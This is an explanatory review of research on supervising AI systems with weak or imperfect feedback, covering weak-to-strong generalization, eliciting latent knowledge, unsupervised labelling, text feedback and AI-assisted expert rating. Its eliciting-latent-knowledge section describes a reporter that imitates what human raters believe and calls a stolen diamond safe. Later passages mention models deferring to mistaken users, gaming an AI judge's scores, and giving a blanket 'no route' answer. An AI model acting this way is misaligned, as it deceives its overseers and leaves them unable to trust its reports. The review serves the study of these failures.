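This evidence consists only of examples chosen to illustrate the behaviour. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and its answer about the code was not quite correct. Some desirable behaviour also failed to generalise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of challenging the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained false assumptions for the model to learn to challenge them.

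### What pretraining contributes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly available language models, which the models' developers had saved at different points in pretraining. Smaller models from the same families acted as supervisors. The tasks were to predict which of two answers was more helpful, or which was more harmless. The researchers left each saved network unchanged and trained only a small output layer on the supervisor's labels.

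The earliest versions were no more accurate than the supervisor. Later versions were more accurate, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. The supervisor and the training method stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from pretraining.

The best-performing versions were those in which a simple linear classifier could most easily read the relevant concept from the network's internal activity. For Pythia and harmlessness, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. But the students were also linear layers on top of the same networks, so a close match was to be expected. Models in which fine-tuning changes the whole network might depend less on how easily a linear classifier can read the concept.

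A student can surpass its supervisor even without pretraining. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in linear regression when both models have the same capacity, follow the same training rule and start with no prior knowledge. The student must receive an intermediate number of labels, because with too few it learns too little about the task and with too many it can reproduce the supervisor's noise.

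This mechanism filters out errors, but it can't add a fact the labels don't contain. Yao and colleagues also accept that students can outperform their teachers without pretraining under special conditions, but they present pretraining as the main mechanism for language models.

### Why the supervisor's bias sets a limit

More labels can average out a supervisor's random mistakes, but not its bias. Yao and colleagues show the consequence in a simplified mathematical model, where pretraining finds the direction in which the data vary most and gives the student a starting point near the right answer. Apart from a term that vanishes in large models, the student's expected error after training is at most

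$$k\,D_0+(1-k)\,D_\infty,\qquad D_\infty=\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here, error means the squared distance between the student's parameters and the ideal ones. $D_0$ bounds the error at the start of training. As training continues, $k$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the bound moves from $D_0$ towards $D_\infty$. In the formula for $D_\infty$, $\delta$ is the size of the training steps, $G$ is the noise in them, $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the right answer, and $\phi$ is the supervisor's bias.

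Smaller steps reduce the first part of $D_\infty$ but leave the second unchanged. If $\phi$ is a tenth of $\mu$, the second part is 0.02, and doubling the bias raises it to 0.08. More labels bring the bound closer to this limit but never below it.

The model also requires the structure found in pretraining to be relevant to the task. In simulations, students that started far from the right answer never became more accurate than their supervisor. Those that started close to it soon did, but with enough training their accuracy drifted back towards the supervisor's.

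Two equally accurate supervisors can also be worth very different amounts. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can learn, $e_{\text{learn}}$, and a part that it can't represent, $e_{\text{filter}}$. For a simple linear student,

$$\text{supervisor's error}=\|e_{\text{learn}}\|^2+\|e_{\text{filter}}\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\|e_{\text{learn}}\|^2$$

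where $A$ is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. Suppose $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5. If 1 of the 5 is learnable, the student's error is 3, and it beats its supervisor. If 4 of the 5 is learnable, its error is 6, and it does worse.

Hurried raters who approve whatever sounds confident are a bad case by this measure, because a language model can easily learn to recognise a confident tone. Raters who occasionally press the wrong button may do less harm, even if they make as many mistakes.

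Developers can't always tell these cases apart from the supervisors' labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the unlabelled data, the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them are identical. In one, the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Developers need some correct labels to tell which situation they are in. How many they need depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on how many features each student has.

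### Learning which labels to trust

If some correct labels are available, developers can use them to learn which of the supervisor's other labels are likely to be right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used such labels to train a small neural network that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activity at the end of the answer. They then trained the student only on the labels with the highest estimates.

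The network learned from correct labels on one set of questions. For general knowledge and mathematics, the researchers then applied it to different sets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the larger students. Every method used the same number of training examples.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Weak labels chosen at random | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
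|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo 2 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In general knowledge, trusted labels were almost as useful as correct ones. In mathematics, choosing the labels carefully added little, because even random labels produced most of the student's improvement. In chess, the results depended on the model family. Qwen3 did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, mainly because the method selected better puzzles to learn from. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student still scored 43.6%.

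The general knowledge results also show that a high PGR may mostly reflect what the student could already do. Before training on any labels, the OLMo student was already far more accurate than its supervisor, so its PGR would have been (73.8 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1), or 81%. Random labels would raise this only to 83%, and trusted ones to 99%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. On that scale, random labels recover 12% of the possible improvement and trusted labels 96%.

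The trust network works less well when the format of the task changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It would also be hard to use with human raters, because developers can't read a person's internal activity as they can a model's. Developers could instead ask raters how confident they are, but when the researchers selected labels by the supervisor's own confidence, the students usually learned less.

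### The diamond and the camera

So far, researchers have been able to look up the correct answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that when only the model has the relevant information, a rater's labels may be unable to teach it to report the truth.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond still seems to be in place. But some actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. As with the robot hand, the raters can't see the important fact, but here the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have forecast the false picture.

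The developers therefore add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

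| What happens | Used in training | Rater's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | No | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 cases and the rater is right about all of them. Both reporters match every label, so the labels favour neither. If the rater makes 20 mistakes, the simulator still matches all 1,000 labels but the translator matches only 980, so training favours the simulator. Collecting more labels from the same rater would make this worse.

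Training may produce whichever reporter is easier to learn. If the predictor records what is at each point in the vault, a translator can search those points for the diamond. But if the predictor's representation of the world has little in common with human concepts, translating it could be much harder than simulating a person.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if there is one plausible way for it to fail. They do not claim that real models will learn the simulator, and they find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural solution.

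In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better methods and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the translator's answer can change. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video. The organisation awarded 32 prizes for ideas that avoided the failures it had already listed, though it described new ways the main types of proposal could fail.

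The experiments by Burns and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But pretraining gave the students little reason to learn how a small language model goes wrong, while it includes a vast amount of text about what people believe and how they are fooled. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that imitating human raters may be easier for future models than imitating small models was for their students, so their results may be too optimistic.

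### Training without human labels

If human labels can teach a model to imitate human mistakes, developers might do better without them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label the examples itself.

Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\bigr)-I(D)$$

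The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, much as peer prediction scores people's reports against one another. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 90%, the sum is about −10.5, and at 60% it is about −51. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$.

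Without the penalty for contradictions, a model could get a high sum by labeling every comparison "true", because identical labels are easy to predict. Those labels would contradict each other whenever the same two answers appeared in both orders.

Suppose a model labels four statements as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels false, true, false, true don't contradict each other, and neither do the opposite labels. The model ranks the first set higher because it fits what the model learned about harmlessness in pretraining.

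Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models on the results. The table compares the models' accuracy after this training with their accuracy after training on other labels.

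| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with the search's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise correct mathematics solutions | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Tell facts from common misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guess which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless answer | One human vote per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

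In the last task, the test counted an answer as better if a majority of four people preferred it. The search therefore predicted people's collective judgement better than training on single votes did, rather than discovering a standard of helpfulness that people lack. It probably did better because each vote contains noise and the model had already learned much of the shared standard from text.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming. These scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models,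 so they don't show which assistant people would prefer.

People still had to say what they wanted. The instruction was to choose the output that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the model had learned what those words mean in pretraining. The researchers also imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they told the model only to pick the better poem, the method did no better than guessing. A few votes from that person would have contained information that the model could not get from pretraining.

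### Three failures of unsupervised methods

The tasks in the table were favourable in several ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Instead of the full search, they used a method that needs less computation and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate. In this method, the model repeatedly relabels examples, using its previous labels as a guide. They also tested methods that look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity, using either no labels or labels only for much easier questions.

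The researchers first added a feature more noticeable than truth. For each mathematics problem, the model had to choose between a correct solution and an incorrect one. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points. In another test, on whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The only exceptions were some methods that combined many signals from the model's internal activity.

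The second change was to make one kind of example rare. Nearly all the computer commands people examine when looking for malicious ones are harmless. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method trained on them exceeded an AUC of 0.75 at telling malicious sequences from safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The best result, 0.87, came from a method trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. Christiano and colleagues had considered this general strategy of training on easy cases. With the smaller 8B model, the same approach reached only 0.67.

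Training on only wrong mathematics solutions worked at least as well as training on a balanced set for two of the methods, but training them on only correct solutions worked much worse.

Finally, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. Some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8, but all of them were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A developer who relied on that confidence could mistake an ideological preference for a fact.

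Combining several methods, or adding labels from easy tasks, helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues did not test the confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues or any method that fine-tunes the whole model.

### Human knowledge and knowledge that no human has

Most of these successes drew on knowledge that people already had. Someone had written down the correct solutions to the mathematics problems and the facts that correct the common misconceptions, even if a particular rater didn't know them. Burns and colleagues point out that similar questions probably appeared in their models' pretraining data. Given five correctly labelled examples in a prompt, their largest models could also do many of the language tasks about as well as after fine-tuning, which suggests the knowledge was easy to elicit.

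Five people who tried to guess which blogger was a man were right only 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model. The human-written posts contained clues that these readers couldn't use well. Researchers could still check the model's guesses because the bloggers had stated their gender.

In a test with images, Burns and colleagues found that a student can also use knowledge it didn't get from human descriptions. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for newer models that had learned from images without category labels. The students became much more accurate than AlexNet. Pretraining had taught them to recognise visual patterns, and the weak labels connected those patterns to categories people use.

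The vault case is harder because the predictor may have information that nobody knows or has recorded. Without correct labels, developers can't train a ceiling model or calculate a PGR. They can test a method on cases people can check, but a human simulator would pass those tests as easily as a direct translator would.

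## Comments and corrections in words

When people know what is wrong with an answer, they can say so instead of only voting against it. A rater who spots the wrong oven temperature in a recipe might write that step 9 should say 180°C, not 250°C. These comments, called text feedback, can convey details that a vote leaves out, but not knowledge that people can't put into words, such as much of what Reddit readers liked in stories.

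By 2016, researchers were training dialogue systems to predict the feedback their answers would get. By 2023, others were asking language models to revise their answers after a comment, then training the models on the revisions alone, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*.

### Training with comments that users won't supply

Users want a good answer at the first attempt, so a model has to learn from comments during training and then answer well without them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. In training, their model answers a question, receives a comment and tries again. The goal is for it to answer new questions well at the first attempt.

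One of their puzzles asks for the shortest route through a grid with obstacles. Partway through training, the model moved one step to the right and wrote that it could go no further. The comment stated that it could move down from there and listed the remaining squares to the destination. On its second attempt, the model gave the correct route.

Simply rewarding a model's attempts both before and after a comment often fails to improve the first attempt, because the model can learn to use comments without getting better at solving problems without them. On logic puzzles, a model trained this way solved 35% before a comment and 64% after it. A model trained on scores alone, with no comments, solved 37%.

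Song and colleagues therefore propose two methods. Self-distillation trains the model to give straight away the answer that it gave after the comment:

1. The model answers a question $x$ with a first attempt $y_0$.
2. A judge writes a comment on that attempt.
3. The model reads the question, its attempt and the comment, and writes a revised answer $y_1$.
4. A program or a judge scores the revised answer.
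5. Training changes the probability of giving $y_1$ in response to the question alone, in proportion to the advantage

$$A=R(y_1)-\text{average of } R(y_0)$$

where $R$ is the score and the average covers several first attempts at the same question. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are right. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, and becomes more likely. The usual method would compare each revision with the average revision. The advantage would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from comments that had worked perfectly.

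Scoring the revisions also gives some protection against bad comments, because a wrong revision has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Even at the end of training with self-distillation, the model got about 10% of the logic puzzles wrong on its second attempt, after receiving a comment.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the comment. The model sees the question and its own answer $y$, and training reduces

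$$L=-\log \pi(c\mid x,y)$$

where $c$ is the comment that the judge actually wrote. This loss supplements ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores.

Learning to predict criticism can improve a model's answers because scores contain little information when nearly every attempt fails. Before training, the model solved only 3.4% of the route puzzles. In the simplified setting that Song and colleagues analyse, the number of attempts needed to work out how to improve from scores alone grows in inverse proportion to the success rate. Comments, by contrast, provide information about each failure. A model that has learned to predict comments can also criticise and revise its own answers after training, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

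### Gains from an AI judge's comments

The trained model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger AI model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the comments. The table shows results on first attempts, without comments. Stories are scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Both attempts rewarded | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
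| Distances in a grid of 0s and 1s | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest route | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The 38.5% for shortest routes may overstate how well training on scores alone works. Song and colleagues observed that a model trained this way could end up answering that no route existed, whatever the grid, which is correct for grids that have none.

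To test whether the content of the comments mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well, so the model must have learned from more in the comments than whether the answer was correct.

But no person wrote these comments, so the gains are not evidence that training can pass on human knowledge. They show that a large model can teach a small one through criticism, sometimes by nearly giving the solution, as in the route puzzle. For the stories, an AI judge also supplied the scores, so the model may simply have learned to write what that judge scores highly.

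Other experiments with AI critics suggest that the form of a comment matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a model that learned from step-by-step criticism of its own reasoning scored 16.11 points higher than one trained on right-or-wrong rewards and 5.27 points higher than one that learned from the reference solution. The researchers found that such criticism changed only the steps where the reasoning failed.

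Criticism of single answers doesn't always help, though. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on open-ended tasks such as chat and creative writing. Adding an AI judge's critiques to training on comparisons raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 39.9 to 40.9 and left Qwen3 8B's at 67.0. When the models were given several failed attempts together with their critiques, the averages rose to 50.2 and 69.3.

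### A person corrects a robot in one sentence

Robotics provides better evidence about human knowledge. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. If someone moves the camera or the table, such a robot may go to the right object but close its gripper a few centimetres too high, and a thumbs-down would record only that it failed.

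In their system, a person watches a video of the failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini converts each part of the sentence into four items:

- the dimension to change, here the vertical one;
- the direction, here down;
- the amount, which can be "slightly", "more" or "much";
- the start and end times, here 1 and 2 seconds.

The system then adds a small push to the robot's own movements during that time. For "more", the push peaks at 0.5 to 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows. Afterwards the robot continues by itself, and the system reuses the correction on later attempts.

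The researchers tested this on a real robot arm after moving its base. They wrote one correction for each failing run of ten trials, which took them 40 to 80 seconds.

| Task | Successes without correction | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, same object (each of two conditions) | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
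| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In simulation, corrections turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on tasks like those in the robot's training, and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers retried only failed attempts and didn't test how many would have succeeded on a second try without a correction.

A correction can also do harm when the robot follows it without checking whether it applies. In one simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave, the researchers took a correction that was right for the attempt the person had watched and applied it to all 50 attempts. It turned five of the nine failures into successes, but it also turned eight of the 41 successes into failures.

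### Why a vision-language model could not replace the person

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini watch the simulated failures and write corrections in the same format. Its corrections fixed none of the failures, even with up to ten tries at each. The researchers conclude that the person contributed a sense of how far the robot had missed and when, which the model lacked.

This comparison involved one small model with a simple prompt, so it doesn't show that AI models in general can't do the job. The researchers cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, controlled a robot directly and sometimes misjudged heights, angles and timing even when it seemed to understand the task. That suggests a similar weakness, but the test didn't involve writing corrections.

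The human corrections in the comparison were unusually good because the researchers wrote them themselves. They knew the format and had chosen how large a push each word stood for. People who had never used the system might do worse.

### What the robot's correction format leaves out

Most of the robots' failures were beyond the reach of any such correction. The researchers sorted the failures of two robot models on unfamiliar instructions:

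| Failure | Share of failing instructions |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task, for example taking the wrong one of several bowls | 47–50% |
| Picking the wrong object, for example a can instead of the milk | 22–25% |
| Reaching the right target but moving too far or too weakly | 22–23% |
| Finishing one step and abandoning the next | 5–7% |

Only errors in the size of a movement fit the format, because its fields are a dimension, a direction, an amount and a time. A person could easily put a different correction into words, such as "the other bowl", but the system has no way to use it.

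The sentence also doesn't change the robot's network, so every new task or change of surroundings needs another correction. The study shows that one human sentence can contain knowledge that fixes a failure, but it doesn't show that training would make the robot retain that knowledge.

### Learning from users' replies

Chatbot users write corrections all the time, when they complain about an answer or ask for changes. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained language models on 14,000 real conversations of this kind. Their method is a form of self-distillation that doesn't need a second attempt. It asks how likely each token of the original answer would have been if the model had already seen the user's reply $o$:

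$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is a token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. In one example, a user wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and objects when the model answers "YES, water is wet". Suppose the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 5%. Then $A_i$ is about −2.5, and training makes the comma less likely. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

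With this training, Qwen3 8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. The smaller Qwen3 4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on it, but its score on difficult mathematics and programming prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The training conversations came from a collection weighted towards those with signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained less and became slightly worse at the difficult prompts.

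Unlike the method of Song and colleagues, this one has no separate score that could reveal a mistaken comment. If a user wrongly insists that 91 is a prime number and the model tends to defer to users, training will treat the model's correct answer as the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this to train a model to behave unsafely. Tayal and colleagues see a similar danger in any method that trains a model to respond to critiques, since the model may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

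Tests that rely on AI judges may understate what human comments contribute. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions that models made with and without users' feedback. The feedback helped models fix the problems that users had raised. But when a model could fix a problem only with the feedback, AI judges often preferred the answer that still had the problem. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on users' feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one, and concluded that the feedback was noisy.

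### From a whole comment to a single choice

Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of a comment they keep. The table uses a simplified version of their scale. Suppose a rater prefers recipe B to recipe A. The rater writes that A is clearer, but that its step 9 should say 180°C instead of 250°C, because 250°C will burn the outside before the middle cooks.

| What training keeps | In this example | What this step discards |
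|---|---|---|
| The whole comment | Everything the rater wrote | Nothing |
| A revised answer | Recipe A with 180°C in step 9 | Why 250°C is wrong, and the praise for clarity |
| A score for each step | Step 9 is bad and the others are good | What is wrong with step 9 and how to fix it |
| A choice between answers | B is better than A | Which step is at fault |

Feedback modelling keeps the whole comment, self-distillation keeps a revised answer, and ordinary RLHF keeps only the choice. Keeping more of the feedback isn't always better. In experiments by Song and colleagues, feedback modelling did better on puzzles, but self-distillation did better on stories.

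Two studies give some idea of how much this loss matters. Both concern reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually reward these models only for making the same choice as people, which a model can do for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such critiques with human ones and found that 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, even from leading models. They add a bonus when the model chooses correctly and its critique overlaps enough with the human one, so everything the person wrote serves only to decide whether the model gets the bonus.

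Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of it. From 12,000 human critiques, an auxiliary model learns to list the points that a good critique of any two answers should make. A checker then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique scores

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that makes two of three points scores 0.8, whether it omits the wrong oven temperature or a remark about the garnish. The score doesn't distinguish between these omissions, so the researchers also use the marks directly. When all of the reward model's choices for a pair are wrong, it receives the marks showing which points it missed and tries again.

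They tested several versions based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, with these average results on seven benchmarks:

| What training used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 67.4% |
| Choices and a bonus for overlap with human critiques | 67.2% |
| Choices and the score for key points | 69.3% |
| Choices, the score, and the marked points as guidance | 70.3% |

Reducing the marked points to a score therefore lost about one of the roughly three percentage points gained. Some of that gain came from a larger AI model, which turned the human critiques into lists of points and supplied examples of correct marking. In another test, Li and colleagues kept the same 60,000 choices and varied how many came with a human critique, from none to 12,000. Results improved as the number rose, which suggests that the critiques added something beyond the choices, although each extra critique also brought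 more help from the larger model.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Methods that learn from raters' critiques assume that the stated reasons are good ones, but people may choose first and think of a reason afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps.

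Some then defended the answer they had not chosen. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star and mentioned the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The experiment doesn't show that raters usually invent their reasons. Some explanations still matched the original choice, and the page did not show the two answers side by side. Many participants may have had no strong preference, since their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. An expert who had rejected an answer because of a dangerous error might well notice the swap, but Wu didn't test experts.

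A comment can also be useful even if it played no part in the choice. The advice to bake at 180°C is just as good if the rater chose recipe B for its photograph. For training, whether a comment is true matters more than whether it explains the choice, and the comment praising the answer about Lucifer was also false. In a route puzzle, a program can check whether following a comment leads to a correct answer. For a story or personal advice, developers would have to ask someone else to judge the comment, who may also be mistaken.

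## Expert raters helped by AI

A rater who misses a mistake may recognise it at once when an AI assistant points it out. The rater then only has to decide whether each problem the assistant raises is real. This could help hurried raters of arguments and programs use knowledge they have but would otherwise overlook. But a rater who can't check a suggestion may accept it anyway, and the rating then reflects the assistant's opinion instead of the rater's knowledge.

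### Twelve experts and twelve teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this with 12 experts from universities in Taiwan who had teaching experience. The experts scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, each with a learning goal and a description of its intended pupil. The scores ran from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, such as factual accuracy, visual design and whether the pace suited that pupil.

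The AI judge, EduPanel, runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and divides the work among three copies of the model. The first watches the video and lists its content and possible errors. The second scores accuracy and coverage from that list, and the third watches the video in the role of the pupil and scores everything else.

In the first round, the experts worked alone. In the second, they saw the AI judge's score and reasons for each item (one dimension of one video), marked how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI judge could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores were deliberately wrong.

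On the 86 items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Eight of the 12 experts improved and none became clearly worse. No comparison group rated the videos twice without AI, so part of the improvement may come from practice or a second look.

The reference scores are a bigger problem. A single researcher set them after reading the experts' first-round scores, their discussion and the AI judge's comments. An expert who moved towards the AI judge could therefore seem more accurate only because the researcher had also moved towards it. The researcher and the AI judge differed on 47% of all items, so the researcher didn't just copy it. Dong and colleagues also repeated the calculation with references that used only the experts' first-round scores.

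| Reference score | Error alone | Error with AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's decision, informed by AI comments | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Mean of the first-round scores | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Median of the first-round scores | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Most common first-round score | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The last three references have the opposite weakness, because they record only what the experts thought before they had help. If every expert missed an error, anyone who later accepted a correct warning about it would count as less accurate. The smaller figures may therefore understate the benefit, just as 0.14 may overstate it.

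### A correction that the experts could not all check

For example, the narrator of a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the division. They copy it before the division begins. The AI judge identified the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

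An expert who had learned the right order but overlooked the slip could confirm the AI judge's correction from memory. The help would then have brought out knowledge the expert already had. An expert who had never learned the order would have to look it up or trust the AI judge. Both experts might give the same improved score. Dong and colleagues count up to 16 items on which the AI judge may have seen something the experts missed, but the scores don't show how often the experts could verify what it told them.

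The experts also agreed with each other more in the second round. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The researchers treat this as independent evidence that the AI judge helped. But the experts had all just seen the same AI scores, which could have made their ratings more similar even where those scores were wrong.

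### Planted errors and overreliance

To test whether the experts were accepting bad advice, Dong and colleagues raised or lowered some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points. They kept only the 26 errors that a viewer could verify from the video.

The experts caught 44% of these, where a catch means marking their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the AI judge's sound scores. They caught 55% of errors of four points, but only 29% of errors of two points. An error like the one about meiosis would probably be harder to catch, because the video alone doesn't reveal it.

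Missing a planted error rarely changed an expert's own rating. Each of the 12 experts saw 26 planted errors, which gave 312 cases. The experts revised their score in 21% of these cases, and 17% of the revisions, or only about 11 ratings, moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. The experts had committed to a score before they saw the AI judge's, which may have protected them. A rating form that showed the AI judge's score first would remove that protection.

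The experts also changed few scores where the AI judge was right. They revised 17% of their 960 ratings on those items, and according to the paper, all these revisions were on about 15 of the 80 items. If both figures are correct, nearly every expert changed their score on those 15 items and nobody did on the others. The AI judge would then have helped by correcting a few widely shared mistakes.

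### Replacing doctors in Rwanda

The AI judge alone had an error of 0.55 across all 120 items when measured against the researcher's reference, less than the experts had even with its help. But the AI judge had influenced that reference, so its lower error doesn't show that the experts are unnecessary. The judge's error was 0.85 against a consensus of the experts' first-round scores, about the same as the median expert's 0.87. It also scored the dimensions that depended on pictures too high, by an average of 0.67 points.

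*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested more directly whether AI judges could replace local experts. It used questions from community health workers in Rwanda, which other Rwandan clinicians and several language models had answered. The paper counts 524 question-and-answer pairs, but most questions had six answers, so there were about 3,000 answers in all.

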